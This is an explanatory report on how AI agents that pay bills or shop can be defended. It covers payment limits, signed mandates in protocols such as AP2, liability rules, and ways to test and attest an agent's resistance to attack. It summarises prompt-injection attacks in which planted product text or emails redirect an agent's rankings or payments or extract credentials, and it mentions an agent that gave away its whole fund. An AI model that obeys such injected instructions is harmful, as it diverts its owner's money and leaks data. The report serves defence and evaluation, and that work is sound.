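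Keeping the agent's money in a separate account has a similar effect. The brokerage Robinhood offers accounts for agents that isolate the funds, set limits and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The accounts also leave the risk with the customer.

Caps protect owners better than they deter attackers. A thief who takes $120 from each of 1,000 owners makes $120,000 without exceeding any owner's cap. The payment scam on the fake programming site involved only $3, which almost any useful cap would allow.

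An approved payee list, like the supplier list that Progent could enforce, targets diverted payments more directly. A bank can enforce one too. The list is weaker if it includes a payment company that forwards money to many recipients, because the bank may see only the company's account. It also doesn't stop an approved supplier from overcharging.

Delaying payments gives the owner time to cancel them. She could delay only payments to new payees, so that regular bills still go out on time. But if the bank emails its warning about a pending payment to the mailbox that the assistant manages, instructions injected through another email could make the assistant delete the warning. A notification on her phone would be safer.

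All these limits have to be in the bank's systems or in software the agent can't edit. Freysa's instructions prohibited every transfer, but it still gave away its whole fund.

### What should a person confirm?

Bank of America's policy of having a human approve outgoing payments works only if that person sees the real payment details. Ordinary software should take the payee, account number and amount directly from the payment order it is about to send, and display them without passing them through the model. If the model writes the summary, an attacker who has manipulated the model can also make the summary look right.

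Her approval should then cover only that order. European payment rules already require something close to this for many online payments, where the code that authenticates a payment must be specific to its amount and payee.

Some banks check whether the name on the account matches the name the owner entered, which would expose a careless forgery. If a supplier's account number has changed, the owner should call the supplier on a number from an old bill, because the attacker may have written the phone number on the new one.

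### Signed payment orders

Technology and payment companies are also designing protocols that let an agent prove it has permission to buy. These protocols depend on digital signatures, which the signer creates with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a document and whether it has changed since.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed authorisations called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, released in April 2026. If the buyer is present, a purchase goes as follows.

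1. The shopping agent assembles a cart with the merchant, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a payment mandate, which authorises the amount.
3. A "trusted surface", a display that no language model controls, shows both mandates to the buyer. If she agrees, either her own credential or a trusted company that provides the agent signs them.
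4. A credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token limited to this purchase.
5. The merchant receives the checkout mandate and the token, and compares the mandate with the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token fits the purchase, then settles the payment.
6. The merchant's side returns receipts, which everyone can keep as evidence for a dispute.

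Both mandates contain a hash of the signed checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. AP2 gives it a different name in each mandate, but the values must match:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed checkout)

where H is the hash function. If somebody attaches the payment mandate to a different checkout, the fingerprints no longer match and the check fails.

A buyer can also authorise purchases in advance. She signs "open" mandates that state her limits and name the agent's public key. Later, the agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a specific purchase, and the merchant and credential provider check that the purchase is within her limits.

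| Document | Who signs it | Who relies on it | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Everyone who checks the mandates | The merchant offered this purchase on these terms |
| Checkout mandate, buyer present | Buyer, or the trusted agent provider | Merchant | The buyer approved this purchase |
| Payment mandate, buyer present | Buyer, or the trusted agent provider | Credential provider, payment processor and card network | The buyer approved this amount for this purchase |
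| Open mandates | Buyer, or the trusted agent provider | Merchant and credential provider | The buyer set these limits for this agent |
| Closed mandates, buyer absent | Agent | Merchant and credential provider | The named agent chose this purchase; a further check compares it with the limits |

A bank can check the payment mandate itself if it acts as the credential provider. AP2 doesn't define what the card network or the bank that issued the card does.

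Visa and Mastercard focus more on identifying the agent. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its web requests to a merchant, and the merchant looks up the agent's public key to check that Visa has approved it. A time stamp and a one-use number help the merchant reject copied requests. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent and the cardholder's permission, so the issuing bank can recognise a purchase by that agent and apply limits to it. These checks help keep out impostors, but an approved agent manipulated by a malicious email would still be recognised as approved.

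The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, also lets a seller tie a payment to the exact contents of a request. Mao and colleagues explain that this makes it harder to reuse a valid credential with a modified request.

Signatures protect an order once someone has signed it. Before then, the agent reads product pages, messages and tool results, and the buyer's signature in AP2 doesn't cover any of these. Aviv and colleagues list enforcing the buyer's limits as a security requirement, but explicitly don't assume that those limits express what she wanted. A fraudster accepted as a merchant can also sign his own checkout, so every signature is valid if the agent chooses his offer and the buyer approves it.

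### Attacks on the payment protocols

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested this weakness on a shopping system they built with AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. The attacker controlled one product's description and planted an instruction in it to rank that product first. The product came first in all ten trials, and in six of them it clearly contradicted the user's request. Without the attack, no irrelevant product came first. The attack didn't interfere with the signatures.

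The test used only one shopping request and one older model, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. It also measured rankings, not completed purchases. A buyer who reviewed the cart could have rejected shoes of the wrong brand, but it would have been harder for her to notice that the agent had passed over a better or cheaper pair, because the trusted surface shows only what she is buying.

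In a second attack, a malicious user claimed to be somebody else and asked for stored credentials. The agent returned another user's private data in two of ten trials. This attack matters more to a company serving many customers than to an assistant with one owner. An ordinary fix is to have the database return only the logged-in user's records, whatever query the model sends.

Debi and colleagues recommend filters such as PIGuard, Data Sentinel and MELON, but Nasr and colleagues had already broken all three with adaptive attacks. Debi and colleagues also recommend checking sensitive tool calls outside the model, and better evidence supports this.

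Both attacks were on version 0.1 of AP2. Aviv and colleagues also cite Lan and others, who found that attackers could reuse that version's mandates or attach them to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against replay and support for purchases made while the buyer is absent. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 across five ways of deploying it. They rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment, and built working demonstrations covering all eight.

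Those ratings are judgements of severity, not estimates of how often attacks would succeed. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their results show that AP2 can be attacked through the agents that use it, but there is no real-world record yet of how often that happens. The results don't cover Visa's or Mastercard's schemes.

### A $120 electricity bill

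Suppose the small firm owes its electricity company $120. An injected email says that the electricity company has changed banks and gives the attacker's account number as the new one. The table compares how each control, used alone, would handle this attack and three others. The daily cap is $150, and the bank enforces the cap, the payee list and the delay.

| Control | Email asks for the bank password | Email changes the payee | Email raises the amount to $5,000 for the real supplier | Someone changes the payee after approval |
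|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived payment token | No password to steal; a stolen token works briefly | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| $150 daily cap | Limits the loss | No effect; $120 is under the cap | Stops it | Limits the loss |
| Approved payee list | Thief can't pay a new account | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
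| 24-hour delay | Time to cancel a payment | Time to cancel | Time to cancel | Time to cancel |
| Person confirms exact payee and amount | Stops payments that she rejects | Stops it if she spots the wrong account | Very likely stops it | Stops it if the approval covers only that order |
| Signed payment order | Blocks payments if the bank also requires her signature | No effect if she signs the wrong payee | Stops it only if her signed limit is lower | Stops it |

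The approved payee list is the only control that reliably stops payments to a changed payee without depending on the owner to notice anything, so it is the most useful one for a firm that pays the same suppliers every month. The owner would still want a broker or a token, because a thief with her password could read the account and might be able to edit the list.

The list is less practical for shopping, where the agent often needs to pay someone new. A small cap, a separate account and confirmation of each new payee would then have to provide most of the protection.

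### Who bears the loss?

In the US, Regulation E is the main rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It limits a customer's losses from an "unauthorized" transfer, which is one that someone else starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the customer. When a thief uses a lost or stolen means of access, such as a card or code, the customer usually loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft. If she tells the bank later than that, she can lose up to $500. If she hasn't reported an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, she can lose all the money taken after those 60 days that a report would have protected.

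However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation adds that she is fully liable if she gives someone authority and that person exceeds it. The bureau had people such as relatives and co-workers in mind, but a bank could make the same argument about an agent. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* reports that a banking source made a similar point to Reuters, saying that transactions aren't necessarily unauthorised if customers shared their credentials.

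The answer therefore depends on how the attacker used the agent.

- **The agent leaks a password and the thief logs in.** The thief made the transfer and never had permission, so the customer has a strong claim. The official interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief got the means of access from her by fraud, and it doesn't let a bank increase her liability because she was careless.
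- **An injected email makes the agent pay the thief.** This is unsettled. The bank can argue that she gave the agent access and that it exceeded its authority. She can argue that the thief really started the transfer, by fraud. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't fit the exception neatly, though the company running the agent might.
- **The customer confirms a forged payee herself.** She started the transfer, even though somebody deceived her, so it generally doesn't count as unauthorised.

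Confirmation can therefore make a theft less likely and still leave the customer worse off if one happens. A signed mandate could have the same effect, since it gives the bank good evidence that she approved the payment but does not show who influenced the agent beforehand.

Regulation E may not protect the owner of the small firm, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern many transfers from business accounts. Under those laws, the firm often bears the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm and the bank had agreed on. For credit cards, another federal rule, Regulation Z, generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but there too people can dispute what the cardholder authorised.

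Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are rewriting their digital service agreements to clarify liability and restrict automated access. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who should pay for a mistaken transfer. But a contract can't take away the rights that Regulation E gives consumers, and The Paypers reports that officials think the law may need clarifying. Until then, an owner who lets an agent pay bills should assume she might have to absorb any loss her limits allow.

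## What evidence of resistance could an outsider check?

An outsider can check a claim that one version of an agent, with particular tools and a particular secret, resisted attackers with a stated amount of knowledge and money while completing a stated share of its tasks. Nobody can check the broader claim that an agent is secure, because it doesn't specify an attacker or what counts as a failure. Cryptography and secure hardware can confirm parts of the narrower claim, such as which program ran or whether a secret leaked, but testing the agent's resistance still requires competent attackers.

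### What testers should report

The table lists the minimum that testers should publish, with entries for an imaginary test of the small firm's assistant.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker can send email and knows the agent's instructions and tools, but can't alter its software. He wants the key file or a payment to a new account |
| Exact configuration | Model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions, memory, filters and payment rules |
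| Feedback and incentive | Attackers see every reply within a minute; $5,000 for each new way in |
| Attempts and attackers | 8,000 emails from 300 people, broken down by person and by goal |
| Success rule | The test bank receives an order for the wrong account, whatever the agent tells its owner |
| Utility under attack | Share of legitimate tasks the agent completes while attacks are arriving |
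| Logs | Every email, tool call, tool result and reply, including emails the agent skipped |
| Expiry | The result lapses when anyone changes the model, tools or rules |

Testers should also report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, as Damianakis and Psounis do, and how many kinds of attack they tried. A method with a higher success rate can still find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment with an automated tester called ASPIRE, in which one search refined attacks that already worked and another looked for new ones. The first succeeded more often (45.5% against 40.0%) but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for the second. In the same research, the classifier PIGuard lowered the success rate more than MELON or spotlighting did, but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities.

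The legitimate tasks should include some that look like attacks, such as an email from a supplier who really has changed banks.

Even a complete account of one test can mislead if the developer ran several and published the best. If an agent has an even chance of passing each test, a developer who runs five will get at least one clean result 97% of the time. If the developer announces each test before it starts, with the success rule and a publication date, outsiders can notice when a result never appears.

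### Proving that a secret leaked

In most contests the organiser decides whether somebody has won, so a winner has to trust him to admit it. A cryptographic commitment removes much of that dependence. Before the contest, the organiser picks a secret s and a long random value n, puts both in the file the agent is guarding, and publishes

c = H(s ‖ n)

where ‖ means joining the two together and H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who extracts the file can publish s and n, and everybody else can compute the hash and compare it with c. The random value matters if the secret is short. Without it, people could guess passwords on their own computers until one matched, and never email the agent at all.

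If a winner posts the file's contents openly, someone else could claim them. To prevent this, she can first publish a hash of the contents combined with her name, then reveal the contents once the organiser has acknowledged her claim.

A match proves that she knew the secret but not how she got it. She might have broken into the server or known the organiser. The commitment also can't show that the agent ever had access to the file, so a dishonest organiser could commit to one secret and give the agent another.

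For payments, the organiser can give the agent a cryptocurrency wallet with real money in it. Anyone can see the balance on a public blockchain, and a successful attacker receives the money without having to claim it from the organiser, as happened with Freysa. But the transfer alone doesn't prove that the agent caused it, because anyone with a copy of the wallet's key could have sent the money.

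The logs can settle some of these disputes if the organiser can't quietly rewrite them. He can include the previous entry's hash in each log entry and publish the newest hash every day. Changing or deleting an old entry would then change every later hash. He could still leave an email out from the start, so each sender should get a receipt that she can look for in the published log.

### What secure hardware can show

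Someone who rents an agent from a company usually can't see what software the company runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. The hardware can also perform remote attestation, which means signing a statement that identifies the program it loaded.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to show that an agent's reply had gone through a particular guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages or actions.

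1. The developer loads an open-source program containing the guardrail into the TEE, and the hardware records a hash of it.
2. The developer then loads the private agent, which has to communicate through that program.
3. For each message x and reply y, the program computes H(x, y), and the TEE signs this together with the program's hash.
4. The user recomputes both hashes and checks the signature against the hardware company's public key.

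In a test with OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud, the checks caught all 210 simulated forgeries, including changed guardrail code and altered replies. Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, but that was still only $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising any of this as proof of safety. In their tests the content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and a reply it wrongly passed would still carry a valid signature. A dishonest developer can also practise against the guardrail, since its code is public. The model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, so the attested code can show which service the agent called, but the user still has to trust that service. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents,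 describes the same limit more generally, noting that a TEE will run whatever code it is given exactly as written.

Attestation is more useful when the attested program enforces a simple rule. If the program allows payments only to accounts on a fixed list, an outsider can read the rule, judge whether it is sensible, and confirm that it was in force. The bank credential would have to exist only inside the TEE, because otherwise the company could make payments without the program.

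*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from the job it was authorised to do. This is closer to what an owner wants to know, but a payment to a forger's account fits the job "pay the electricity bill" unless the limits specify the right account.

### Attesting the test itself

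Hardware can also tie a test result to the model tested. Developers don't want to give auditors their models, and auditors don't want to give developers test questions they could train on. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides load their material in encrypted form into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and the signed record goes into a public log. A user can later obtain an attestation that the model answering her is the one that was tested. Changing the model changes its hash, so a developer couldn't present an old result as applying to the changed model.

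The prototype is a long way from testing a commercial agent. Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering knowledge, summarising and toxic content. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on similar processors without a TEE and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The model produced fewer than two tokens a second in the TEE, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. The researchers expect that using graphics processors with built-in TEEs could bring the extra cost down to about five times, but at the time such hardware couldn't spread one large model over several processors.

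Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so people can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test questions.

None of the three benchmarks involved an attacker. To attest a prompt-injection test, the auditor would need to put the whole agent inside the TEE, with its tools, instructions and memory, and let attackers send it messages. The signature would then show that the stated agent faced those messages, but not whether the attackers were skilled.

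### Rechecking a proof

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that every behaviour of a modelled system has some property, under stated assumptions. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programs that check each logical step. If researchers write their proof for one of these programs, an outsider can download the files and run the check herself, without having to trust the researchers or follow the argument.

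An outsider who checks a proof with a proof assistant still has to read the theorem, because the software will accept a valid proof of a statement that is useless or that rests on an assumption no real mailbox satisfies. She should also use it to list any steps the researchers assumed without proof.

A tester still needs to check whether the company's software matches the system in the proof, and can do so at unusually low cost. Suppose the proof covers a runtime monitor, the software that allows or denies each tool call, and applies no matter what the model requests. The tester can then replace the model with a small program that attempts to misuse every tool. This program could make millions of calls without using any tokens, and the tester would compare each of the monitor's decisions with the one that the proved rules require. One wrong decision would refute the claim that the deployed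 monitor follows those rules.

Secrecy needs a different test, in which the tester runs the system twice with different secrets and everything else the same, then compares whatever reaches the attacker, including error messages. Any difference is a potential leak. This test would expose the flaw that CaMeL's developers demonstrated, where a program stopped only if a secret had a certain value. Computer scientists call the property being tested noninterference, which means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on the secret data.

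An outsider should also try to violate the proof's assumptions: call a tool by a route that avoids the monitor, send an email that the software mislabels as trusted, or have the agent edit its own supplier list. These tests cover the places where a sound proof is most likely to fail in practice, and the company only has to provide a test copy. Passing them doesn't prove that the code is correct.

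### A better email challenge

Irarrázaval's challenge was simple and open to anyone, and most of its flaws could be fixed. Dziemian and colleagues had already shown with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena that hundreds of people will attack agents if they get live responses. An outsider might learn more from a challenge that works as follows.

1. **Fix the terms.** The organisers publish the agent's configuration, the success rule, a commitment to the secret and a closing date. They put the prize money in a wallet that the agent can spend from.
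2. **Use a fresh agent for every conversation.** Each attack arrives in a new copy of the mailbox, among the same dozen ordinary emails. The agent has no memory of earlier attackers.
3. **Show attackers the replies.** They see whatever the agent sends them and can answer it, which allows the slow, patient approach that Irarrázaval thought most dangerous.
4. **Give the agent real work.** A third of all conversations are legitimate tasks, such as answering a customer or paying a bill. The published result includes how many the agent completed.
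5. **Add weaker controls.** Some attackers unknowingly face an older model, or the same model without its defensive instructions. If they fail there too, their attacks were probably poor.
6. **Plant flaws.** Other attackers face copies with a known weakness, for example a payment rule that checks the supplier's name but not the account number.
7. **Hold several rounds.** An open round comes first, then one for paid specialists, then one in which automated attackers start from the best ideas so far. If the developer fixes something between rounds, the later results belong to the new version.
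8. **Pay specialists for their time.** A prize pays nothing for two weeks of careful work that fails. A fee does, and the organisers can require a written account of everything the specialist tried.

The planted flaws are the most important addition, because a contest that nobody wins looks the same whether the agent was strong or the attackers were weak. If the specialists find nothing in the real agent, that is meaningful evidence of resistance if they found nine out of ten planted flaws, but means little if they found only two. The share they find gives a rough estimate of how many real weaknesses they would find, since the organisers can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

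Controls matter for a similar reason, and they would also show how much the defensive instructions contribute, which Irarrázaval's challenge left open.

### What it would cost

Willison's (2026) figures for Fiu work out to about 8 cents an email. A fresh agent that holds conversations and does real work would use more tokens, so the rough estimate below assumes five times that cost per conversation. It covers 18,000 conversations: 8,000 attacks on the real agent, 2,000 on the weaker controls, 2,000 on copies with planted flaws, and 6,000 legitimate tasks.

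Prizes match the Arena's. For the specialists, Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour comes to roughly $250 after inflation.

| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Model use, 18,000 conversations at about 42 cents | $7,500 |
| Prizes for the open round | $40,000 |
| Ten specialists for 80 hours each at $250 an hour | $200,000 |
| Total | $247,500 |

This estimate leaves out the organisers' own time, which could be considerable because they would have to build a simulated bank and settle disputes. The factor of five is a guess, but it hardly affects the total. Even at fifty times Fiu's price, model use would cost $75,000, well under half the cost of the specialists.

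A buyer would learn more from the ten specialists than from the three million or so additional emails to Fiu that the same money would pay for. Without the specialists, the whole challenge would cost about $47,500, which most companies that sell agents could afford.

### What companies and governments offer

Bug bounties are the most direct way for an outsider to get paid for successfully attacking a commercial agent. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks that work at least 50% of the time and use a third party's text to make a user's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive data. Anthropic requires reports to include steps detailed enough to reproduce the problem.

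A company needs some rule like this to filter out flukes, but 50% is a high threshold for a system that responds differently each time. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would not qualify, yet it could still be profitable if repeated many times. Outsiders also can't calculate a success rate from a bounty, because they don't know how many people tried and failed.

Government work so far consists mainly of shared vocabulary, guidance and research. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to measure and improve agent security (FedScoop, *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*). Its AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February, and one of the initiative's three priorities is research on agent security and identity (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on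 agents and mitigations, open for comment until 18 December. Agreed terms would at least make it easier to compare two companies' test results.

Guidance on testing is more developed for fixed benchmarks than for adaptive attackers. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft meant to make such tests valid, transparent and reproducible. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own recommended practices. These exclude red teaming and agent testing, and refer readers to CAISI's draft and other documents for agent testing. NIST also runs a testbed that keeps its data hidden from developers, as an injection test would need to, but the first three tasks are in image analysis.

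The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI have been more directly involved in attacking agents. The UK institute sponsored the Arena and helped design its scenarios. CAISI contributed to the analysis and plans to use the attack data to improve its own measurements and advise on future competitions. Their involvement does not mean that either approved a product.

In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices include collecting and keeping evidence, which anyone investigating a diverted payment would need.

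NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which the agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment on its own can therefore cause a control incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that actions produced by prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside this definition, though a hijacking may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A count of control incidents will therefore understate how often attackers hijack agents.

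NIST also published ten design principles for agents' identities on 27 October. They include separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and recording its actions in a log it can't alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST considers guardrails alone insufficient and admits that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

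Buyers should check what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can meet it and still sell an agent that a well-written email can hijack. Common Criteria, an older international scheme for security products, is a better template. Its certificates apply to one version in one configuration, and evaluators judge attacks by the time, skill, knowledge and equipment they require. But an evaluation often takes many months, and developers now replace their models faster than that.

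### Should testers publish the attacks?

Publishing working attacks is dangerous because many will also work on other products, as the Arena's transfer tests showed. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw with one update, but retraining a model takes longer and may not remove the weakness, so publication could help thieves for months. It could also spoil the test, because developers could train on the published attacks.

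Secrecy also has drawbacks. Without seeing what the attackers sent, an outsider can't check a success rate or tell whether 1,000 successful attacks used 1,000 different ideas or small variations on one. Researchers at other institutions need real attacks to build defences, and owners can't protect themselves from a problem they haven't heard of. After researchers stole keys through coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, all three companies paid bounties, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of them published a security advisory or requested an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, so people still using older versions had no warning.

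Dziemian and colleagues withheld most of their attacks from the public but released the test environment, so anyone can try new ones. They also offer to run the full set against a model on request. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of the work, though they have to trust Gray Swan for the part they can't see. Damianakis and Psounis released all of their generated attacks. Full release is easier to defend for automated attacks on a test benchmark than for a method that empties real accounts.

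A company can warn owners without publishing the attack by announcing at once which versions are affected, what an attacker could do and which permission to switch off. Testers can immediately publish the failed attempts, the counts and the rule for judging success, and withhold the working attacks for a fixed period while the developer responds. If they publish a hash of the withheld set on the first day, an auditor who later gets access can confirm that no attacks have been removed since.
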